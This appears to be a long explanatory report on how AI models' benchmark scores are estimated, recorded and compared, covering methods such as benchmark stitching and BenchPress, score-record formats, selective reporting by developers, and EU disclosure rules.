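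The difficulties come from the answers of 183 models to more than 78,000 questions. On answers kept out of the calculation, the formula gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 83 percent of the time. In a demonstration with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one dataset of toxic comments, this method estimated the model's ability much more accurately over the first 200 questions than random selection did. The method requires many earlier models to have answered the questions in full, so it cannot reduce the initial cost of a new benchmark.

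### Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

Other organisations now do much of the independent testing, and some are far faster than HELM was. Artificial Analysis published results for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, whereas the first HELM evaluation took a year. Speed matters because developers replace their models every few months.

Artificial Analysis publishes a general index, and Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Neither repeats HELM's combination of everyday tasks and seven kinds of metric. Each organisation can run its own tests on many models, but a reader who combines their tables is again comparing results from different tests and conditions.

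Their funding raises similar questions to HELM's. Artificial Analysis is itself a business, and Epoch AI built FrontierMath with OpenAI's money.

The cost of testing also now depends more on the length of each answer than on the number of questions. HELM used about 406 million tokens per model on average, and most of its prompts were much longer than the replies. The 275 million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 used on Artificial Analysis' tests were all output. One run of PaperBench costs $9,500, nearly as much as HELM's entire evaluation of J1-Jumbo. PaperBench has only 20 papers, so an evaluator has little room to cut costs by sampling a tenth of them.

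An independent tester also has to choose between keeping its method fixed and updating it. After its overhaul of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI would have to retest older models to bring them back into the comparison, and it can do that only while their developers still offer them.

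## Estimating missing scores from reported ones

When nobody can run a missing test, researchers can still estimate its result from the scores that exist. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so researchers can compare models that have few or no tests in common. One method puts all models and benchmarks on a single scale, and another predicts each missing score separately.

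### Benchmark stitching

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from different tests using a method called benchmark stitching. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the paper. The resulting ranking includes Google DeepMind's own models, so the company has an interest in it, but the code is public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

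The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. This is much like the Rasch model that Stanford CRFM uses for single questions, but it works on whole benchmarks, so it needs only the published averages.

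Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. An invented model, Oak, scores 73.1 percent on a test of difficulty 0. Since σ(1) = 0.731, Oak's capability is 1.0. Another model, Rowan, scores 50 percent on a test of difficulty 1.5, so its capability is 1.5. Rowan is the stronger model, although its score is 23 points lower. The formula also predicts the two missing scores, 81.8 percent for Rowan on the easier test and 37.8 percent for Oak on the harder one.

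We need a model that took both tests, or a chain of models that connects them, to compare the tests' difficulty. If a third model, Willow, scored 62.2 percent on the easier test and 26.9 percent on the harder one, its capability is 0.5 above the easier test's difficulty and 1.0 below the harder test's, so the two difficulties are 1.5 apart. In a chain, one model could link the easy test to a medium one, and another could link the medium test to the hard one.

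Without any chain, the scores can't show which model is better. Adding 10 to both Rowan's capability and the harder test's difficulty would leave Rowan's predicted score at 50 percent, because only the difference counts. Rowan could therefore be far above Oak or far below it. The software would still produce a number for each model, because it also penalises large values, but those numbers would be no basis for comparing the two.

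In the invented score matrix, Alder and Cedar share no test, but they can be compared through Birch, which shares tests with both. With all slopes set to 1, Alder's 95 against Birch's 94 on Knowledge puts Alder 0.19 above Birch. Cedar's scores on Science and Office tasks put it 0.30 above Birch on average, so Cedar comes out 0.11 ahead of Alder. If Birch had scored 93 on Knowledge instead of 94, Alder would have come out 0.06 ahead of Cedar, so a one-point change in a third model's score on a nearly saturated test is enough to reverse their order.

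Estimates are steadier when each model has results on more benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover 19.5 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. From these scores they estimated 253 unknown numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark except WinoGrande, a common-sense test. They fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1 to give the scale a starting point and a unit. A computer then adjusts the unknowns to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, which takes a few seconds.

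The estimated capabilities look plausible. GPT-5 comes first with 2.65, followed by o3 and Grok 4 with 2.51, while the original GPT-4 has 1.60. Predictions of individual scores are less accurate. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly left out a tenth of the data and predicted it from the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. By comparison, GPT-5's lead of 0.14 over o3 raises its predicted score by at most 3.5 points on a test with a slope of 1.

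### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current index uses Bayesian statistics, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so it can show how uncertain each estimate is. Its units are arbitrary. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent extension of the method, explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort has 150. To make the values easier to interpret, Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score for a given ECI.

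The index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critical essay, compares the index with IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals in both. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. This objection matters most to people who use the index to measure the speed of progress.

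The ranking still depends on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for fields such as software engineering and mathematics. These generally keep the difficulties and slopes from the main index but recalculate each model's capability from its scores in one field. There is also less evidence for some models than for others. According to a comment from Epoch AI's side in the discussion of its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the organisation prioritises testing leading models, so coverage of smaller ones is "spottier".

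### How BenchPress fills an empty cell

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a method called BenchPress to predict individual scores. They tested it mainly on their filtered matrix from May 2026, which was less than a quarter full. BenchPress works in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score s with the logit transform, log(s / (100 − s)). A score of 50 becomes 0, 90 becomes 2.2 and 99 becomes 4.6. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where one point can represent a large difference in ability.
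2. It subtracts each benchmark's average from the converted scores and divides by their standard deviation, so that easy and hard benchmarks are on the same footing.
3. It fits a formula with two hidden factors to the known cells and uses the same formula to fill the empty ones.
4. It reverses the first two steps to turn the predictions back into ordinary scores.

The formula in the third step is

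x(m, b) = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

Here u₁ and u₂ are two numbers that describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ are two numbers that describe the benchmark. Nobody decides beforehand what they stand for. The software starts with random values, holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it finds the best ones for the models, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty discourages extreme values, and the final prediction is the average from ten random starts.

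Suppose a model's known scores are on average 0.8 standard deviations above the benchmark averages. The model's hidden numbers are 0.5 and −0.4, and a benchmark it has not taken has hidden numbers 0.6 and 0.5. The second step has already set the overall average and the benchmark's offset to zero, so the prediction is 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 0.9. If the benchmark's converted scores have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted converted score is 0.2 + (0.9 × 1) = 1.1, which corresponds to a score of 75.0 percent.

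Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of factors and found that two factors gave the lowest error on hidden scores. The strongest pattern in the completed matrix was general capability, with leading models at one end and small or old ones at the other. The next strongest separated coding and long-document work from online search and competition mathematics.

### How accurate the predictions are

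To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from all the other scores. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when they used each benchmark's average as the prediction.

| What BenchPress had to work with | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| Half of the model's scores | 4.6 |
| The model's scores on five chosen benchmarks | 3.93 |
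| Five random scores of a newly released model, and only older models for comparison | 4.83 |

The five benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. The 3.93 somewhat understates the error because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose these five by how well they predicted scores in the same matrix, and counted the known scores as predictions with no error. A model in the matrix has 31 scores on average, so up to a sixth of the "predictions" were scores BenchPress already had. A cheaper set of five benchmarks gave an error of 4.55.

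The figure for new models, based on 27 releases, also counts known scores as zero errors. The median error appears to fall to 2.57 points when ten scores are known instead of five, but much of that improvement comes from counting more zeros. Grok 3 Beta's error fell to 0.5, but it has only 21 scores in the matrix, so almost half of its errors were zero by definition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, and its median error with ten known was still 5.7.

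BenchPress ranked two models correctly 92.1 percent of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 83.8 percent of the time over all pairs. About 77 percent of the pairs were at least five points apart, so these figures imply that it ranked only about 56 percent of the closer pairs correctly, slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. This estimate is approximate because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the completed tables to pick the top tenth of models on a benchmark, they typically found 72.4 percent of the right ones.

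The results hold on more than one snapshot of the data. BenchPress's median error was 4.43 points on the larger matrix of August 2026 and 2.87 on a matrix of HELM results. Its improvement over a simple guess was smaller on the HELM matrix, where using the benchmark's median score as the estimate gave an error of only 4.12.

Other methods perform similarly. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) predicts missing results from the correlations between benchmarks, and a method based on hidden factors was not significantly better. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg et al., 2026) uses a neural network trained on artificial tables. The network was more accurate than a standard regression method on BenchPress's data but less accurate on two other sets of scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict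 scores from five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points with the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 without them. The names may have helped it recall published results, which would not help with unpublished scores.

### The argument from correlated scores

If a few numbers can predict most of a model's results, fragmented reporting might matter less than the number of missing scores suggests. Two developers could report different tests and still reveal nearly the same information about their models.

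There is substantial evidence that missing scores can be estimated from reported ones. For 127 of 132 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, and the median of these strongest correlations was 0.97. In the blocks of their score matrix with no missing entries, two factors accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation between models. Lin and Lin built a ranking from published scores, and it agreed well with benchmark results they had held out.

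Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The correlation between GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of online search, is 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this correlation does not show a real relationship between the two kinds of work. Choosing the best of more than a hundred possible partners for each benchmark also favours correlations that are high by chance. The complete blocks are small too. The one with the most benchmarks has only six models, which can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors have a good chance of describing most of the differences.

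Even a genuine correlation of 0.97 leaves room for errors that matter. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, from the smallest to the best. Predicting them from another benchmark with a correlation of 0.97 leaves errors with a standard deviation of

20 × √(1 − 0.97²) = 4.9 points.

These estimates are accurate enough to separate a strong model from a weak one. But the six leading models that Zhang and colleagues compared on SWE-bench Pro, using the same scaffold, spanned only 4.9 points. The correlation is high because the table contains both very weak and very strong models, whereas customers usually choose between models of similar strength.

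The strength of the correlation also depends on the tests. Lin and Lin repeated their analysis on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, using nearly complete results for 30 model configurations. The rank correlation between the overall ranking and results on individual tasks excluded from it averaged only 0.25. These were older models from three families, so the figure may not apply to current ones, but it shows that scores on different tests are not always as strongly correlated as scores on the popular benchmarks.

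### Where one scale goes wrong

A single capability score predicts the same ranking of models on every test, but Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests geographical knowledge with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding and Google DeepMind more on images. Someone who chose a coding model by its general score could therefore pick the wrong one.

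More dimensions help with this problem. BenchPress uses a second factor, and *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model. But estimating the extra dimensions also takes evidence. If a developer has published only mathematics scores for a model, those scores reveal little about whether it is unusually good or bad at coding. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the matrix.

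Scores for the strongest new models are also difficult to estimate, because the method has to learn from weaker ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests methods that estimate a benchmark score from a tenth of its questions. When the methods learned from weaker models and then had to predict the top 30 percent, all but one did worse than averaging the model's results on randomly chosen questions, and the exception was not clearly better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines estimates based on comparisons with reference models. Removing the strongest reference models harmed the estimates much more than removing the weakest.

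Neither experiment tests stitching or BenchPress directly. But BenchPress also predicted new models' scores better when it learned from recent models than when it learned from the oldest third, and stitching has a similar weakness with new benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, its difficulty is hard to estimate from the data. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

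### Which tests to keep and how much to count them

An estimate of overall ability also depends on which scores go into it. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin ranked the same models in two ways, first using a small, balanced set of tests and then using every available score. They placed the scores on a common scale, much as Ho and colleagues did, and checked the rankings against benchmarks they had held back.

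Keeping all the other benchmarks instead of only ten selected ones raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 among models with at least three scores on the selected tests. In a broader group, it rose from 0.765 to 0.802. Old and easy tests can still contribute, because a benchmark the leading models have saturated may separate weaker ones.

Keeping every benchmark creates a different problem, because similar ones can dominate the result. If a developer splits one benchmark into two of equal difficulty, stitching counts it twice, as Ho and colleagues point out. Lin and Lin address this by comparing the written descriptions of benchmarks and giving less weight to those that closely resemble others. To test this, they added four exact copies of a benchmark to their table of 354 model configurations and measured how many places the configurations moved in the ranking on average.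 Ideally, none would move, since copies contain no new information.

| Share of the benchmark's scores that the copies repeat | Places moved with equal weights | Places moved with less weight for similar tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The weighting helps when models have scores on all the copies, but does slight harm when few do. With four copies, each of the five identical tests gets a fifth of the original weight. A model with all five scores gets the full weight for that skill, but a model with only the original score gets a fifth of it. So although the method is designed to treat the tests fairly, it weights the same skill differently across models when developers report different tests.

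The problem also arises with real benchmarks. Typically, only about 36 percent of the models with a score on one benchmark also had a score on the benchmark most like it. Lin and Lin therefore tried calculating each model's weights using only the benchmarks it had scores on. When a quarter of the scores were copied, this reduced the average change in rank to 0.15 places. The weighting made rankings more stable but did not significantly improve how well they predicted the results that Lin and Lin had held back.

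### Mixed test conditions and withheld scores

Statistical methods cannot undo differences in how evaluators ran the tests. Ho and colleagues combined Epoch AI's own runs, which use consistent methods, with results from elsewhere, which often do not. When different setups gave several results, they used the highest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prioritized the figure in the developer's release announcement. Their BenchPress method therefore predicts the score that would be publicly reported, and an independent evaluator might get a different one.

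Lin and Lin's data suggest that differences in test settings matter. They removed 38 benchmarks for which the sources had unresolved differences in settings, then compared results for the same models and targets. The rank correlation with the held-back results rose from 0.794 to 0.815 for the full collection, and from 0.743 to 0.791 for the ten selected tests, even though there was less data. However, removing the benchmarks also changed the mix of subjects, so the improvement may not come entirely from more consistent conditions. The advantage of the full collection over the selected tests also shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

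Scores are harder to estimate when they are missing not at random, meaning that whether a score is missing depends on its value. Suppose a model's results on five tests differ from what its general ability would predict by +6, +3, 0, −3 and −6 points, and its developer publishes only the best three, which average +3. A simple method that uses this average to predict the other two results overestimates them by 6 and 9 points.

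The usual check would not reveal such large errors. A researcher can test the method only on published scores, by hiding each in turn and predicting it from the other two, which gives errors of 4.5, 0 and 4.5 points. The method looks more accurate than it is on the unpublished scores, which are the ones readers need, because the developer has withheld the results that would expose its mistakes. All the accuracy figures for BenchPress come from the same kind of test on published scores.

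Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such behaviour. They compared models' capabilities on nine recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with those on ten that no major developer had. Models did 0.12 units better on the first group, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so the result was not statistically significant.

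That is mild evidence against large, systematic exaggeration. But the comparison covers only 19 benchmarks, so it could miss a moderate effect. It also counts a benchmark as reported if any developer has ever published a score on it, so it cannot detect a developer that reports a test for one model and withholds the result for the next.

Lin and Lin simulated selective reporting by removing scores from the nearly complete BIG-bench data. Their rankings were less accurate when a score's chance of being removed depended on its value than when they removed a similar number of scores at random, and the rankings got worse as that dependence grew stronger. Lin and Lin do not know how strongly a score's value affects whether developers report it, so they cannot calculate a correction for published scores.

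### When an estimate is enough

An estimate can replace a test when a few points would not change the decision. A company that needs a model that scores at least 70 percent on a benchmark can drop a candidate predicted to score 40 and spend its testing budget on candidates near the threshold. A developer can use predictions to follow a model's progress during training and save expensive tests such as PaperBench for the most promising versions.

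Predictions are more useful with a measure of their reliability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a separate program to identify the cells where BenchPress is likely to be wrong, based on how much evidence there is and how far different prediction methods disagree. Among the 20 percent of predictions that it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. The program can also give a range meant to contain the true score 90 percent of the time. A table that includes estimates should show these ranges and mark which scores come from real tests.

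An estimate can also show which published scores are worth checking. If a developer reports 85 percent but the estimate from other results is 60, the model may have a special strength, the evaluator may have used a different setup, or the test questions may have been in the training data. Only further testing can tell these explanations apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves write that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails, whether it may have seen the test before, and how it handles new kinds of data.

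Comparing models with similar scores also requires actually testing them, preferably with the same setup and enough questions or repeated runs to measure a small difference. Actual testing is also needed for any benchmark on which few models have been tested. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's filter removed such benchmarks, and a test that only one developer reports provides almost no data for a statistical estimate.

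Estimation is of limited use for safety, where published results overlap least. Of the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried to match with another, a collection of safety tests was the hardest to match. Its best correlation was 0.62, with HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. One collection cannot show that safety scores are unpredictable in general, but how well a model writes code is a poor basis for inferring how it responds to harmful requests.

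## Shared records, disclosure rules and the case against one common suite

Scores are hard to compare when evaluators did not record how they ran the tests. Every Eval Ever, the public collection of results that Batzner and colleagues describe, gives evaluators a common format for recording this but lets them choose their own tests. Stricter proposals would require developers to disclose results or to run a shared set of benchmarks.

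### One result and its record

Hugging Face's score of 63.7 percent for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, obtained with HELM's harness, would normally appear in a table as a model, a benchmark and a number. Batzner and colleagues use this result as an example. Its record in Every Eval Ever would look roughly like this:

| Part of the record | What it covers | Entry for this result |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the contributor copied the result from a publication | Hugging Face, a third party; copied from its blog post |
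| Model | Developer, name, and the online service or local software that ran the model | Meta, LLaMA 65B; software blank if unknown |
| Harness | Name and version | HELM |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, prompt and so on | Five solved examples; temperature blank if unknown |
| Result | Score, metric, range, and whether lower is better | 0.637, accuracy, 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Answers (optional) | Prompt, reply and score for each question | A separate linked file |

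The same model's 48.8 percent from EleutherAI's harness gets its own record. The software that checks submissions does not treat the two records as duplicates, because they list different harnesses. If someone submits a third score without naming the harness, the software gives a warning but accepts the record, which shows that the harness name is missing.

The project's maintainers do not decide which of two valid results is right. No one can quietly change or delete a submitted record. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record or marks the old one as retracted, so people who relied on the original can still find it.

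The entry for the metric matters because programs can compute the same metric differently. Researchers who compress models often report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). It is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. The predictions were identical, and the scores differ only because the text has about 1.28 tokens per word.

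Few people will fill in such a record by hand, so Batzner and colleagues wrote programs that convert the output of three common harnesses automatically, and they made most fields optional. Older results with poor documentation can therefore be included, but many of their fields are blank.

### What the records leave out

By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, in 31 formats. The number of distinct models is lower, because the list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and one for "Human". Many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones, according to IBM Research's article about the project, *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

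Contributors nearly always supply some details and rarely supply others.

| Field | Share of records that have it, averaged across the 31 formats |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Service that ran the model (inference platform) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the answer | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |

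These averages overstate how often details are reported, because they weight every format equally, regardless of how many results it contributed. Over 70 percent of the results come from the research-paper site alphaXiv. Counted result by result, the platform is missing or unknown about 99 percent of the time. Platform and temperature are reported about equally often when both are averaged across formats. IBM Research's figures, 2 percent for platform and just under 25 percent for temperature, show a much larger gap because the first counts results and the second averages formats.

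Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a website that builds on this collection. The site merges different names for the same model and traces each score to a specific test. For example, it traces a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported on a version called MATH-500.

The site covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The results come from Every Eval Ever, so they show the same gaps in more detail but don't independently confirm them.

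Developers appear to report their test settings less often than outsiders do. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 percent of them. The figure for developers probably overstates the problem, because settings can get lost when someone copies a score into a database. Google DeepMind, for example, published notes on its sampling settings for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

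Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2 percent of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 percent. Some of those differences could be due to chance, since the threshold isn't adjusted for the number of questions in a benchmark.

### Rerunning 14 HELM benchmarks

Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check whether old results can be repeated. They reran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores with HELM's own, question by question. They matched questions using a short code computed from each prompt and its correct answer, so only identical questions would match. The matching worked for 39 of the 42 model-benchmark combinations.

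The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, which tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same item. Both sides had 1,000 questions, numbered the same way, but none of the questions were the same. HELM picks the questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones. A newer version of a standard data-processing library had put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different questions. Anyone who matched the questions by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without noticing.

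The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on a test of reasoning in ordinary language. HELM recorded empty answers and a score of zero, while the rerun produced answers and a low but positive score. Pythia had answered in the original run too, but each reply began with a line break. HELM's settings treated the line break as the end of the answer, so the software discarded everything after it.

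On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of the scores agreed for all three models. This test uses a temperature of 1, so answers vary from run to run. If a model has probability p of getting an item right each time, two runs agree on that item with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

With p = 0.04, this gives 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92 percent. So two runs of a model that nearly always fails would agree this often by chance alone. Real items differ in difficulty, which raises the agreement further.

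Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues could not establish why, but numerical precision or the software that ran the model might explain them. The team could find the empty answers using the shared record, but needed HELM's more detailed files to explain them. HELM publishes those files, along with every prompt and answer. A release announcement gives only the total, so nobody could investigate a developer's score in this way.

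### What a shared format cannot do

A common format makes a missing temperature setting easy to see, but it cannot make anyone publish a result. IBM Research acknowledges that developers and leaderboard operators can still withhold important details. The project rewards large contributors by letting them become co-authors of its papers, and EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to make a score appear on a model's public page. These rewards will attract people who want others to see their results, but they give developers no reason to publish scores they would rather hide.

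The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind both projects, says on the Evaluation Cards site that "silence about a safety benchmark is itself information". This is only partly true, because a blank entry is suspicious if readers know that the developer ran the test, and the format cannot show whether it did.

Reuel and colleagues chose not to grade developers' reporting or set a pass mark. They want to make gaps visible without enforcing a standard, partly because earlier forms and checklists put people off and few used them. In their earlier study of social impacts, they went further and called for policies requiring developers to be transparent.

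### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk, such as the risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. Anka Reuel, a lead author of *Evaluation Cards*, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code.

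The chapter's ten commitments don't specify any benchmark or a common format for results. Companies that sign it promise to run "state-of-the-art" evaluations that suit the model and the risk. Benchmarks are one example in a list of methods that also includes simulations and attempts by testers to make a model misbehave.

The rules on disclosure are stricter, but mainly benefit the regulator. Before putting a model on the market, a company must normally send the EU's AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. It must explain how it ran and scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples are too few to check a score, but they show what the prompts looked like, and the Office can ask for more.

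The public gets much less, because companies publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Two companies could follow the code and still publish no benchmark in common. The code also has little bearing on ordinary scores for mathematics or office work, unless those abilities contribute to a systemic risk.

One provision could help add missing results to the public record. Companies that sign must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This provision, too, covers only research on systemic risk.

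The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Other official texts suggest a need for common tests but do not choose any. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed using safety benchmarks alongside capability measures to identify models that pose systemic risk. Regulators would presumably have to agree on particular tests, but the Centre describes safety benchmarks as still in development. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments' call for evaluation across languages and cultures as a general aim.

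### The case for a required core

The main argument for a required core of benchmarks is that it would guarantee overlap. If every developer had to report the same five tests, readers could compare any two new models on all five, whatever other tests their developers chose to report. Developers could not leave out a poor score on a core test without visibly breaking the rule.

Scores on five tests could also help readers estimate a model's scores on the others. BenchPress, the method for predicting missing scores, had a typical error of about four points when given a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks. Running five tests would be little extra work for a large developer, which probably runs most of the popular ones anyway.

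The argument is strongest for safety, where developers of leading models publish almost no results on the same benchmarks. Market pressure is unlikely to fix this, since a developer gains little from publishing a mediocre safety score.

### The case against a fixed suite

A required test would give every developer a reason to train for it. In an extreme example, the tiny models trained on the answers beat the leaders on nine HELM Lite scenarios. Without training on the answers, a developer could still collect data that resembles the required tests and neglect skills they don't measure. Keeping the questions secret would help, but then outsiders could not check them for mistakes, and someone would have to run the tests on every model.

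Fixed lists also age quickly. GPT-5.2 scored 100 percent on AIME 2025 in the year the test came out. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation five months later. HELM, the closest thing to a common suite, replaced 11 of its 16 core scenarios within 13 months. A regulator that had written any of these tests into law probably could not have replaced it before it became outdated. The EU code avoids this problem by asking for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, but it does not guarantee a shared test.

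A single suite would fit some models badly, especially those for languages other than English. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 242 multilingual datasets and found that 56 percent of the dataset-language pairs were translations from English. Translated questions can sound unnatural and require knowledge that matters mainly in English-speaking countries. The tests best grounded in local culture tend to cover few languages. Anyone designing a required suite would therefore have to choose between translated questions for everyone and good questions that can't be used to compare models across languages.

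Many languages have few tests. The ten best-resourced languages typically have tests in 14 kinds of task, while most of the others have tests in one to three. Across all the datasets, only about 25 combinations of dataset and language cover safety or toxicity. Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend building new tests in each language with the communities that speak it, which is close to the opposite of a uniform suite.

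These objections apply more strongly to a large, permanent suite than to a small one that changes. Having all developers report the same five tests can be useful even if those tests don't capture everything about a model. The difficulty is deciding who would choose and retire the tests. Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of solving coordination problems by "adding another standard in isolation", and have more confidence in infrastructure that combines existing work.

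### Proposals in between

Some rules would limit selective reporting without prescribing the whole list of tests. Suppose a developer runs eight tests and its model scores 91, 88, 84, 79, 72, 65, 58 and 47, an average of 73. The rule determines which of these results readers see.

| Rule | Published scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks its best four | 91, 88, 84, 79 | 85.5 |
| Two required tests (here 72 and 58), plus the best four of the rest | 72, 58, 91, 88, 84, 79 | 78.7 |
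| The developer names four tests before it has any results | Any four | 73, if it picks blindly |
| The developer publishes everything | All eight | 73 |

Requiring a small core of benchmarks and letting developers add others reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. The main benefit is that every developer must report the same two scores. Readers should compare models on those two and treat the rest as examples of what each model does well.

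Declaring tests in advance lets readers see which results are missing. If a developer declares 20 tests and publishes 12 results, readers know to ask about the other eight. It doesn't make developers use the same tests, since each can declare different ones. Clinical trials have been registered in this way for years. Reuel and colleagues included a field in their records for a link to such a declaration, but none of the 635 benchmarks had one.

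Advance declarations would also be hard to police. Developers test their models throughout training, so a company could see its early results and then declare the benchmarks on which its model was already doing well. A rule could prevent this by requiring declarations before training starts, but some of the benchmarks the company will want to use may not exist yet.

Publishing every result would be the most direct way to deal with selective reporting. Singh and colleagues asked Chatbot Arena for a version of this. Anthropic gave METR 212 scores for Claude Mythos 5.1, which suggests that a developer can at least compile such a list. But a rule would need to define what counts as a result, because a company may run one test hundreds of times on unfinished versions of a model, and few readers would want all of those scores. A workable rule might cover only the released model and require developers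 to report the number of runs with each score.

Some results may also be unsafe to publish, such as details of how well a model plans an attack. Under the EU code, developers send the full results to a regulator, the AI Office, and publish a summary for everyone else. This makes it harder to hide a bad result from the regulator, but a customer comparing two models still has to rely on what the developers choose to publish.
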